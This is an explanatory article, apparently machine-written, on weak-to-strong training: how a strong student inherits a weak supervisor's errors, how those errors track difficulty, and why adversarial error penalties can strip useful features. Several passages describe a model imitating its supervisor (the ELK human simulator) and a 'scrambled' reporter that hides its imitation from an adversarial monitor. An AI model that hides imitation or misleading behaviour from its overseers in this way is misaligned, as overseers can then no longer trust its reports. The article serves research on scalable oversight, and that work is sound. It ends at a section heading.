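# Supervisor errors and task difficulty: a limit on debiasing students trained on weak labels

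## Training a strong student on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable model, the student, on labels from a weak supervisor, which is a less capable model or a person. Developers use it when correct labels are scarce or when nobody can produce them reliably, as with a program too long for any reviewer to follow. The student has usually learned a great deal from pretraining, its first long phase of training on general text, so the weak labels only need to bring out an ability it already has. But weak labels contain mistakes, and these tend to fall on the hard inputs. Any method that tries to keep the student from learning the mistakes has to account for this overlap between mistakes and difficulty.

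### The setup and the performance gap recovered

Much of the research follows a design that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It is an analogy for the future problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves, with a small model standing in for the human supervisor. They split a dataset with known answers into two halves and fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of one half. Its predictions on the other half, including the wrong ones, became the weak labels. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy, called the strong ceiling, estimates what the student could do under perfect supervision.

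To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% on the test set, the student 75% and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

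Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It was usually around 0.1 on the comparisons of chatbot replies that OpenAI uses to train reward models.

PGR ignores what the student could do before it was trained on weak labels. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) argues that weak supervision has achieved something only if the student beats an untouched copy of itself, and that Burns and colleagues left this comparison out. They did make it for chess, where some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model without fine-tuning. The objection still matters when interpreting a PGR. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi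 (2026) used a supervisor that averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Their largest student reached 86.0% on its labels and 87.0% on true labels, which gives a PGR of 0.97. The same student scored 79.4% without fine-tuning, so most of the apparent recovery was there before training. Their own measure, which they call recovery, uses that score as its baseline instead of the supervisor's and comes to 87%, so it should not share a table column with PGR.

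### The truth or a model of the supervisor

A student can fit weak labels by learning to give the true answer or by learning to predict what the supervisor would have answered. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the names that researchers still use for these outcomes. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI forecasts what a security camera will show, and a second part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening in the room. People who watch the video write the reporter's training answers. The reporter might become a direct translator, which puts what the forecasting part has worked out into human terms, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would give. The two agree whenever the people are right. If a thief takes the diamond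 and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Training on weak labels favours the simulator over the direct translator. If the supervisor is right on 70% of the training inputs, a perfect direct translator agrees with 70% of the labels and a perfect simulator agrees with all of them. Christiano and colleagues point out that any labelling mistake gives the simulator the lower training loss, and that the two tie if there are no mistakes. Burns and colleagues likewise note that in their setup, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should become a perfect imitator of the supervisor, with a PGR of zero.

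Real students mostly land somewhere in between. They see limited data for a few passes, they may already represent the truth well, and some of the supervisor's mistakes are awkward for them to reproduce. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turned this last reason into a theorem for a simple case, in which the student fits a linear function on top of fixed features and training minimises squared error. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they cannot. The student's squared error is then

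student error = A + (the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express)

where A is the error that would remain even with true labels. The rest of the supervisor's error drops out, and the student beats its supervisor exactly when the part that drops out is larger than A. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two cases, yet the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The theorem does not carry over to full fine-tuning, which is not linear in the labels. Its lesson for the choice of a supervisor probably does: the error rate alone does not determine what the student inherits.

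### Three kinds of supervisor error

A supervisor error is any case where the weak label differs from the true label. These errors can be random at a given difficulty, systematic, or concentrated in one class, and a student's chance of avoiding them depends heavily on the type.

Errors are random at a given difficulty when, among equally hard inputs, nothing about an input predicts whether its label is wrong. The supervisor may still err more often on harder inputs. Random errors are fairly harmless. If a supervisor gets 30% of yes-or-no labels wrong at random, the true answer is still the more likely label for every input, so a student that fits the labels well will lean towards it everywhere. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier on a model's features for SciQ, a set of science questions. They flipped true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a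 weak model's. With enough data, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

A supervisor makes systematic errors when it follows a misleading cue. The human labeller who trusts the camera, for example, relies on a reassuring picture, which is misleading whenever someone has tampered with the lens. In a second version of the SciQ test, the supervisor was a classifier that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all of its mistakes. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also flipped the labels of the longest prompts in each dataset, and the student learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model.

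A supervisor's errors are concentrated in one class when it mislabels one kind of answer and gets the other right. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a test of a financial question-answering agent, includes a small but clear example. One task was to catch users' requests for advice among harmless questions. A 12-billion-parameter model wrongly flagged none of the 52 harmless questions but caught only 3 of the 8 requests for advice. Its labels were 92% correct overall, and every mistake was a "no" that should have been a "yes". A 7-billion-parameter model made four mistakes in each class. These proportions are rough because the test had only eight requests for advice. A student that fits the larger model's labels would learn to answer "no" too often, and more labels from the same supervisor would not correct this.

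Real supervisors make all three kinds of error. For a method that tries to remove the influence of errors, it matters most how each kind relates to difficulty. Prompt length, or a preference for "no", can predict the supervisor's errors without revealing much about how hard the input is. Errors that are random at a given difficulty can be predicted only from difficulty.

### Why difficulty needs its own measure

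Difficulty here means how hard an input is by a measure that does not use the supervisor's own mistakes; otherwise the definition would be circular. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on text compression, the difficulty tiers depend on which of three Claude models, from the smallest (Haiku) to the largest (Opus), solve a problem in a single run. A problem is easy if all three succeed, and medium if Haiku fails and a larger model succeeds. This suits the paper's purpose, but if Haiku were the weak supervisor, its labels would by definition be entirely correct on the easy tier and entirely wrong on all the others. Inputs that Haiku got wrong because of an irrelevant cue or chance would count as hard, so nobody could tell how closely the supervisor's errors follow difficulty.

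Several independent measures exist, and Burns and colleagues tried three. Chess puzzles from the website Lichess come with a rating based on how often human players solve them. For language tasks, they trained a series of models of increasing size on true labels and defined an input's difficulty as the size at and above which every model gets it right. This measure is independent only if the series excludes the supervisor. They also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned many of these comparisons into ratings. On mathematics, these ratings agreed reasonably well with human levels and with the confidence of weak models, but on some language tasks they agreed little. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though the extra context may have made them easier for small models. A puzzle that is easy for people can also be hard for a model. A difficulty measure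 should therefore be checked against the models in use, and a disagreement between two measures is a reason for caution about both.

MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, has the most convenient published measure of difficulty. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) reports that the problems cover seven subjects and that each problem has a level from 1 to 5, which ranks its difficulty within its subject. A level-5 prealgebra problem is therefore not necessarily as hard as a level-5 number theory problem.

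### How closely errors follow difficulty

On MATH, small models make far more errors as the difficulty level rises. The table gives accuracy on a 500-problem subset from *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026), a paper on correcting reasoning errors while a model writes its answer. The figures are for models without that correction.

| MATH level | 32-layer base model, accuracy | Share of its answers that are wrong | 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy |
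|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 65.1% | 34.9% | 62.8% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 51.1% | 54.4% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 69.5% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 20.3% | 79.7% | 27.3% |
| 5 (hardest) | 10.4% | 89.6% | 14.2% |

If the base model supplied weak labels, about one in three would be wrong at level 1 and nine in ten at level 5. Fine-tuning it on true labels first, as Burns and colleagues did with their supervisors, would change these error rates, but probably not how steeply they rise with difficulty. They rise about as steeply for the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer models make far fewer errors on this benchmark. The open model Gemma4 31B got 97% of its attempts right in tests by Jiang and colleagues, so finding a pattern in the errors of a supervisor that strong would require a harder dataset.

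This overlap is called entanglement, meaning that a signal of where the supervisor errs is also a signal of which inputs are hard. Entanglement varies in degree and may grow as the supervisor improves. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) analyzes arithmetic mistakes by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and separates structured errors, such as answering 1006 to 34 × 29 when the answer is 986, from errors with no such pattern. Structured errors made up 58% of the mistakes at 0.5 billion parameters and 84% at 7 billion. As the models learned arithmetic, random errors became rarer and the remaining mistakes were concentrated on hard problems, especially those that need a carry. A very weak supervisor may thus make many errors that have little to do with difficulty, while a fairly good one errs mainly on hard inputs.

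Some supervisors' errors show almost no link to difficulty. In *A Report on the llms evaluating the high school questions* (2025), Spark-lite scored 33%, 33%, 40% and 30% on questions of four rising difficulty levels, while ERNIE-Speed-128K fell steadily from 50% to 27% on the same questions. The scores are rounded multiples of 1/30, which suggests about thirty questions per level, so Spark-lite's lack of a trend is only a rough finding.

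Errors can even become less common as difficulty rises. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose accuracy on Swahili problems rose from 4.5% at low difficulty to 35.7% at medium difficulty. The model mostly reasoned in Swahili on the easy problems but almost always switched on the medium ones, apparently to a language it handles better. Its failures on easy problems came from the language it reasoned in, so a difficulty score would have flagged the wrong inputs. A supervisor's confidence doesn't reliably expose such mistakes either. Uzunoğlu and colleagues note that confidence scores often give high trust to errors a model makes with confidence.

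Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with the same error rate but with the errors on different inputs. In one set, they flipped the labels on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, which put the errors on hard inputs. In another, they flipped the labels on which it was most confidently correct, which put the errors on easy inputs. The students' results varied widely depending on where the errors were.

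A student trained on weak labels should use its existing knowledge without copying the supervisor's errors. Debiasing, which means changing the training so that a model stops relying on a cue that predicts the labels but not the truth, seems like a natural way to achieve this. One form of debiasing is an error penalty, a training term that penalizes the student when a second model can predict the supervisor's errors from the student's outputs or internal features. If the errors follow prompt length, the student can stop using that cue with little loss in performance. If they follow difficulty, the student's information about how hard an input is also predicts them, so the penalty discourages the use of information that the student may need to solve hard inputs. Most real supervisors make both kinds of errors in the same dataset. The problem is to stop the student from copying them without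 reducing its ability to solve hard inputs, where a student stronger than its supervisor is most useful.

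## How penalising error prediction can remove the features that solve hard inputs

An error penalty adds one term to the student's training objective:

total loss = loss on the weak labels + λ × (how well an adversary predicts supervisor errors from the student)

The adversary is usually a small model that estimates the probability that an input's weak label is wrong. It bases this estimate on the student's answer, confidence, or internal features, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much fit to the weak labels the student gives up to make the adversary fail. The student and the adversary usually train in turns. The adversary can learn only from inputs whose weak labels are known to be right or wrong, so the method needs trusted labels, a small set known to be correct.

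Most of the theory relevant to error penalties comes from fairness and privacy research, which uses almost the same objective but with an adversary that tries to recover a person's sex or age instead of a supervisor's mistakes. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, write this objective as (1 − λ) times the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss.

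### The proposal to make a reporter useless for predicting beliefs

The idea of aiming such a penalty at a supervisor's mistakes comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Christiano and colleagues had suggested adding a weighted term to the reporter's loss, such as the reporter's complexity or computation time, to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the 197 entries to a contest that followed in early 2022. One group of entries proposed training a reporter that doesn't help predict what people will believe.

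The reasoning is that a human simulator must contain a model of how people think, so its activations should help another model predict people. A developer could test this by training an auxiliary model to predict the person's behaviour from the reporter's activations, then penalising the reporter when the auxiliary model succeeds. An honest reporter also gives the person's answer whenever the person is right, so the method needs a definition of "predicting people" that differs from reporting well. The Center suggested that the auxiliary model could predict either the person's answers to questions they are uncertain about or how uncertain they are. The second option suffers from entanglement because people are mostly uncertain about hard questions, so a reporter that carries information about difficulty helps to predict their uncertainty without simulating anyone.

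An error penalty is a narrower version of this proposal. Its adversary predicts the supervisor's errors, the only cases in which the two reporters differ.

The Alignment Research Center gave this family honourable mentions but no prizes, because the Center had a counterexample. Any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is very hard to adapt to any other task, like scrambled code that still runs but whose parts nobody can reuse. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating honestly, a scrambled simulator is still simpler than an honest translator, and training may find it. The auxiliary model would learn nothing from the simulator's activations, so the penalty would be low, but the reporter would still repeat the person's mistakes.

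So a low penalty does not show that the student has stopped imitating the supervisor. The rest of this section covers the opposite failure, in which the penalty works as intended on the adversary but the student loses its ability to solve hard inputs.

### An invented example with 1,000 inputs

In an invented example, a dataset has 500 easy and 500 hard yes-or-no questions, and the true answer is "yes" for half of each. The supervisor mislabels 5% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones. Within each group, its mistakes are random and equally common whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". The student has an internal feature that is active only on hard questions and helps to solve them.

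| | 500 easy inputs | 500 hard inputs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weak labels | 25 | 200 | 225 |
| Supervisor accuracy | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Student accuracy with the feature | 98% | 90% | 94% |
| Student accuracy without the feature | 98% | 60% | 79% |

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simple nonlinear model in which the student learns easy features from its supervisor and gets hard features, which the supervisor cannot capture, from its own pretraining. If real students behave like this model, the features that let them surpass their supervisors are also the ones most likely to be active on inputs the supervisors get wrong.

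An adversary that sees the feature learns whether an input is hard, and nothing more about its label. How much does that help it to predict errors? The usual measure is the fall in its uncertainty, in bits. If a label is wrong with probability p, the uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Without the feature, the adversary has only the overall error rate of 22.5%, which leaves H(0.225) = 0.769 bits of uncertainty about whether a label is wrong. With the feature, the error rate is 5% for the easy half of the inputs and 40% for the hard half, so the average uncertainty is ½ × 0.286 + ½ × 0.971 = 0.629 bits. The feature therefore removes 0.14 bits, about 18% of the original uncertainty. All of this reduction comes from difficulty, since the feature does not help the adversary identify which labels on hard inputs are wrong.

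The student can bring the penalty to zero by dropping the feature and any other sign of difficulty. Its accuracy then falls from 94% to 79%. If the strong ceiling is 94%, the PGR falls from 100% to (79 − 77.5) / (94 − 77.5), or about 9%.

If the same supervisor's 225 mistakes were spread evenly over easy and hard inputs, difficulty would not help predict them. The penalty would therefore not remove the feature, and the student would keep its 94% accuracy.

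Training on the weak labels does little to preserve the feature, because losing it only slightly reduces the student's agreement with them. Suppose that, within each difficulty group, the student's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. A student that is right on 90% of the hard inputs agrees with 58% of their weak labels (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and a student that is right on 60% agrees with 52%. A thirty-point drop in accuracy on hard inputs therefore lowers agreement by only six points. Over the whole dataset, accuracy falls by fifteen points and agreement by three, so a developer who checks the student only against held-out weak labels would miss most of the damage.

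The λ at which training prefers to drop the feature can be calculated if the student is trained with the usual log loss and its confidence matches how often it agrees with the labels. Log loss is higher when the model gave the label a lower probability. The feature improves the student's answers on hard inputs and lets it be less confident where the labels are unreliable. Removing all information about difficulty raises the loss on weak labels from 0.67 to 0.85 bits per input and lowers the penalty by 0.14λ, so training favours removal once λ exceeds about 1.3. Nearly all of the increase in loss comes from the student no longer being able to adjust its confidence, and worse answers on hard inputs account for less than 0.01 bits.

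Whether difficulty helps the adversary also depends on how the adversary is scored. If it must call each label "right" or "wrong" and is scored on accuracy, difficulty does not help. Even among hard inputs 60% of labels are right, so its best guess is always "right" and its accuracy stays at 77.5%. If it gives probabilities and is scored with log loss, it gains the full 0.14 bits from difficulty. A developer who trains with log loss but reports the adversary's accuracy could conclude that there was nothing to remove.

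In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) encountered the same overlap between supervisor errors and task difficulty while trying a different remedy. They found that simply filtering out wrong weak labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones.

### Penalties on answers and penalties on features

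The loss in the example arises because the adversary takes a feature as input. Suppose instead that its only input is the student's yes-or-no answer, and that the student always answers correctly. The supervisor mislabels both classes equally often, so 22.5% of the weak labels are wrong whether the student answers "yes" or "no". The answer therefore carries no information about errors, and the penalty does not hurt the student.

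This penalty does not detect imitation either. If a student reproduces every weak label, 22.5% of the weak labels are wrong among both its "yes" and its "no" answers, so its penalty is also zero. To distinguish this student from the truthful one, the adversary must receive the true label alongside the answer. Any mismatch between the two then reveals a supervisor error when the student is imitating, and the adversary gains the full 0.77 bits. It still gains nothing from the truthful student. The 94% student from the example makes more mistakes on hard inputs, where the supervisor also makes more, so the adversary gains about 0.003 bits from it. Giving the adversary the true label requires no new data, since its training already needs trusted labels to identify supervisor errors.

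A well-calibrated student, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, would be 98% sure on easy inputs and 90% sure on hard ones. An adversary that sees this confidence can infer the difficulty and recover the 0.14 bits. The simplest way for the student to avoid the penalty is to report 94% everywhere. Its answers do not change, but it is now overconfident on hard inputs, so a reviewer can no longer use low confidence to decide which answers to check. A developer who penalises outputs should therefore apply the penalty only to the chosen answer and not to the probability, or accept worse calibration.

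A penalty on internal features affects earlier steps in the computation. Solving a hard problem generally takes steps that an easy one does not, such as carrying a digit in a multiplication. A feature that tracks the carry is active on the problems where weaker models tend to fail, so an adversary with access to that layer can use it to predict the supervisor's errors. The student needs the carry to reach the answer, even though the final answer may contain no trace of it. The problem is worse in earlier layers. Near the input, the network's state still contains more or less the whole question, so a strong enough adversary could judge the difficulty from the question itself, and the student could prevent this only by discarding the question.

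### What linear and nonlinear adversaries detect

So far the adversary has been able to use any pattern in what it sees. Real adversaries belong to some limited family of models, and the penalty can act only on what that family can detect. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines information relative to such a family, as the amount by which its best model predicts an attribute better than a constant guess does. Features guard the attribute against the family if that amount is close to zero.

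A linear adversary predicts supervisor errors by adding up the features with fixed weights. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average feature vector. Here the two classes are the inputs the supervisor labelled correctly and the inputs it got wrong.

Now suppose the feature in the example has a sign. It is +1 on hard inputs where it points to "yes", −1 on hard inputs where it points to "no", and 0 on easy inputs. Since the supervisor's mistakes are equally common in both classes, the positive and negative values cancel, and the feature averages 0 on both correctly labelled and mislabelled inputs. A linear adversary therefore learns nothing about the mistakes from it, and a linear penalty leaves it in place.

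A nonlinear adversary can use the square of the feature, which is 1 on every hard input and 0 on every easy one, and so gives it the same 0.14 bits as difficulty. A small neural network with one hidden layer can approximate the square well enough, so replacing a linear adversary with a slightly larger one may make a harmless penalty destructive. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method designed to remove information from features so that nonlinear adversaries can't recover it either. In tests on gender in word embeddings, some settings reduced the accuracy of a probe, a classifier trained to predict the attribute, to nearly random. Groups that had been visibly separate in the feature space became indistinguishable. Applying this method to supervisor errors would probably remove the signed feature.

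The linear case is safe only while the supervisor's errors are balanced between the classes. Suppose the supervisor still gets 200 hard inputs wrong, but 150 of them are really "yes" and 50 are "no". Let the sign point to the truth 90% of the time, as in the example. The feature then averages about +0.36 on the mislabelled inputs and −0.10 on the correctly labelled ones. A linear adversary can use this difference to predict the errors, and a linear penalty pushes the averages together, which weakens the sign the student needs. LEACE would do this with the smallest possible edit to the features, but even that edit can remove the direction the student relies on.

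Linear methods can also hide an attribute in a model's features yet leave it recoverable from a classifier's answers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no attribute is hidden from a simplified family of linear models, the answers of a yes-or-no classifier built on the same features do not reveal it to that family either. This guarantee fails when there are more than two possible answers. Their counterexample places the data in the four quadrants of a plane, with the attribute true in two opposite quadrants and false in the other two. No straight line separates true from false, but a four-way classifier can give each quadrant its own answer, which reveals the attribute completely. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, a student could therefore pass a linear test for error information and still reveal the supervisor's errors through the option it picks.

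A student's later layers are nonlinear, so it can still use whatever a linear adversary missed. This preserves useful features such as the signed one, but it also preserves imitation. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that even a nonlinear adversary may miss some forms of dependence, depending on its loss function. There is usually no reason for an honest student's features to be hidden, whereas a scrambled simulator of the kind the Alignment Research Center described would be hidden by construction. A stronger adversary is therefore more likely to find difficulty than imitation.

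### When no student can avoid the loss

In the balanced version of the example, a representation containing only the true answer would satisfy both demands, since it predicts the truth perfectly and doesn't predict the supervisor's errors at all. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) describes each representation by how much information it carries about the target and about the attribute to be hidden. Ideally, a representation would carry all the information about the target and none about the attribute, but this may be impossible if the two depend on each other, whatever the architecture or training method. For an error penalty, the target is the true answer and the attribute is whether the supervisor is wrong. These depend on each other whenever the supervisor mislabels one class at a higher rate than the other.

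Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a number on the resulting loss. They consider a yes-or-no predictor that says "yes" equally often in two groups, a condition called demographic parity. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true answer is "yes". Their theorem is

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference between the two base rates

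To prove this, suppose that the predictor outputs "yes" for a share q of each group, and that the base rates are b₀ and b₁. In group 0 it must be wrong on at least a share |b₀ − q| of the inputs, because that many "yes" answers are missing or surplus. In group 1 it must be wrong on at least a share |b₁ − q|. These two lower bounds add up to at least |b₀ − b₁| for any q.

For the error penalty, group 0 contains the inputs the supervisor labelled correctly and group 1 those it got wrong. An output penalty that fully succeeds makes the student's answers independent of the group, which is demographic parity. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 500 inputs and "no" for another 500, and the supervisor again makes 225 mistakes, but all of them are "yes" inputs that it labelled "no". The base rate of "yes" is then 100% among the mislabelled inputs and 275/775, or 35.5%, among the others. The student's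 error rates on the two groups must therefore sum to at least 64.5 percentage points, even if it could otherwise answer every input correctly.

The least harmful way for the student to comply with the penalty is to say "yes" to 35.5% of each group. It is then right on all 775 inputs that the supervisor got right, but the penalty makes it repeat about 145 of the supervisor's 225 mistakes, which it was supposed to avoid. Its accuracy is 85.5% instead of a possible 100%, and its PGR is 36%.

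Real supervisors can be worse than this. All five errors of the 12-billion-parameter model in *FinVeriQA* were missed requests for advice, while only 3 of the other 55 inputs were such requests, so the bound is about 0.95. A student under a perfect output penalty would have to miss nearly all of the requests that the supervisor missed. This would barely lower overall accuracy, because the group is so small. Zhao and Gordon also note that overall error can stay low while a minority group has a large error.

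If the penalty only partly equalises the "yes" rates, the floor drops by the remaining difference between them. In the 1,000-input case, a student that says "yes" 20 points more often on the mislabelled inputs has a floor of 44.5 points instead of 64.5. Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult dataset, which contains records from the 1994 US Census. A neural network predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, while an adversary tried to predict the person's sex from the network's last hidden layer. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much.

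| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the error rates for men and women | Gap between men and women in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Raising the penalty's weight to 5 closed most of the gap and added 0.9 points of overall error. Raising it from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap. At a weight of 50, both groups' error rates were about four points higher than without the penalty. The theorem explains little of this increase, since its floor at that weight is only about 17 points and the measured sum of the two error rates is 36. Most of the extra error probably came from damage to features that the network needed to predict income.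 For an error penalty, this suggests trying several values of λ and stopping where the adversary's score levels off, because raising λ further makes the student less accurate without hiding anything more from the adversary.

The bound applies to an adversary that is given the student's answer but not the true label. Equalised odds, a criterion from fairness research, compares the groups separately among inputs whose true answer is "yes" and among those whose true answer is "no". A perfect predictor always meets it. An adversary that is given both the answer and the true label enforces this criterion, so errors concentrated in one class do not force a loss on a truthful student. Giving the adversary the true label does not solve the problem for internal features, because they still reveal difficulty within each class. A later section covers penalties that compare only inputs of equal difficulty.

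### Removing a redundant cue can also hurt

All the losses so far involve a feature that the student needs. A penalty can also reduce accuracy when it removes only a cue that adds nothing to what the student's other features already determine. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) demonstrates this. Earlier work had suggested that accuracy drops when a model loses a spurious cue because the remaining features are too noisy or because the removal damages them. Khani and Liang ruled out both explanations and still found a loss.

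The analysis uses linear regression without noise. The core features z determine the target exactly, and the spurious cue s is a function of z, so it adds no information beyond z. The model has more features than training examples, as is common in deep learning, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The analysis assumes that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

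Their simplest case has two core features and one training example. The true target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the cue is s = z₁ + αz₂, for some number α. In the training example z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. A model without the cue fits this with a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, since it has seen nothing about z₂. A model with the cue can split the work, with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. That has a smaller total squared weight, 2 instead of 4. On a new input it predicts

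z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

The cue gives the model a weight of α on z₂, a feature that never varied in training. Removing the cue sets this weight to zero. If α is 2, the model is right on every input before the removal. Removal makes the model worse if α is between 0 and 4, and better if α is outside that range.

Their general result is similar, in that removing a cue tends to hurt when the cue and the target are related in the same way in the directions that the training data cover and in those that they leave out. A developer therefore cannot use the cue's correlation with the labels to decide whether removal is safe. Khani and Liang prove that removal can hurt even when the dataset is balanced, meaning that the cue and the target are independent. This matters for weak-to-strong training because hard inputs are likely to involve combinations of features that are rare in the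 training data, and a redundant cue may be what lets the student apply its knowledge to them.

Khani and Liang also trained nonlinear networks on two image datasets and a logistic regression on a set of comments. The first network identified the digit in the left half of an image, and the cue was the label of the digit in the right half, which matched the left digit 90% of the time. The second predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the cue. The logistic regression detected toxic comments, with identity terms such as "gay" or "black" as the cue. They used 1,000 labelled examples for each image task and 500 for the comments.

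| Task | With the cue | With the cue set to its worst value | Without the cue | Without the cue, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 92.7% | 47.3% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Lipstick | 83.5% | 66.7% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 74.9% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Removing the cue lowered average accuracy by about a point or less and made the models much more robust to changes in the cue. The effect differed widely between groups, however. Accuracy on celebrities with both lipstick and earrings fell from 95.0% to 84.1%, while accuracy on those with only earrings rose from 33.3% to 59.1%. On the digits, the gap between the two models narrowed as the number of labelled examples grew, which fits the explanation that the cue matters most when training data are scarce.

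The last column shows a partial remedy. Khani and Liang used the model with the cue to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, then trained a model without the cue on both the true labels and the new ones. In the linear case this recovers the predictions of the model with the cue exactly, and in the experiments it recovered half or more of the lost accuracy. Weak-to-strong training usually has plenty of unlabelled inputs, but there the model with the cue is the student before debiasing, which may already have copied the supervisor's errors and would pass them on through its labels.

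## What earlier debiasing experiments lost, and on which inputs

Most measurements of how much accuracy debiasing loses come from tasks where the training labels are correct and the developer knows the misleading cue in advance. The standard example is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. In MNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, implied hypotheses tend to share many words with their premises, and negation words often mark a contradiction. A classifier that relies on these cues can get many labels right without comparing what the sentences mean, but it fails on inputs where the cues point to the wrong label.

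Around 2019, researchers began to correct for such cues with a bias-only model, a weak classifier that takes only the cue as input. Like a weak supervisor, it is often right, and its mistakes are systematic.

### How three methods use a bias-only model

To capture word overlap, the bias-only model may receive the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. To capture cues within the hypothesis, it receives the hypothesis alone. We write b for the bias-only model's label probabilities and p for the main model's.

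Product-of-experts trains the main model through a combined prediction:

p′ = softmax(log p + log b)

This multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1. Training lowers the log loss of p′ but changes only the main model, which is used alone at test time. Suppose the main model gives each label a probability of one third, and the bias-only model gives entailment 80% and the other two labels 10% each. The combined prediction p′ then equals b. Each example pushes the main model towards the true label in proportion to 1 minus the probability that p′ gives that label. If the true label is entailment, the push is 0.2, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If it is neutral, the push is 0.9. The main model therefore learns little from examples where the cue points to the right label and more from examples where it points to a wrong one.

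Learned-mixin, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer proposed in 2019, lets the main model decide how much of the bias-only model to mix in:

p′ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

Here g(x) is a non-negative number that the main model computes for each input. A value of 0 gives ordinary training and a value of 1 gives product-of-experts. The main model could set g(x) to 0 everywhere and keep using the cue. To prevent this, training adds a penalty on the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b), which keeps the bias-only part from becoming uniform. The developer also has to choose the weight of this penalty.

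Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularization, which changes the training target and leaves the weight of each example alone. It first trains a teacher, a model identical in design to the main model, in the ordinary way. For each example, β is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the true label. The method then flattens the teacher's probabilities t according to β:

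target for label j = tⱼ^(1−β) / (sum of tₖ^(1−β) over all labels k)

The main model learns to match these targets. Suppose the teacher gives entailment 90%, neutral 8% and contradiction 2%, and β is 0.8. Raising each probability to the power 0.2 gives 0.979, 0.603 and 0.457, which add up to 2.04. Dividing each by this sum gives the targets in the last row.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
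|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, and target if β = 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Target if β = 0.5 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Target if β = 0.8 | 48% | 30% | 22% |

Flattening keeps the labels in the same order unless β is exactly 1, when all targets become equal. Otherwise, the student still learns the right answer from examples that the cue solves, but with less confidence.

### What BERT lost on three tasks

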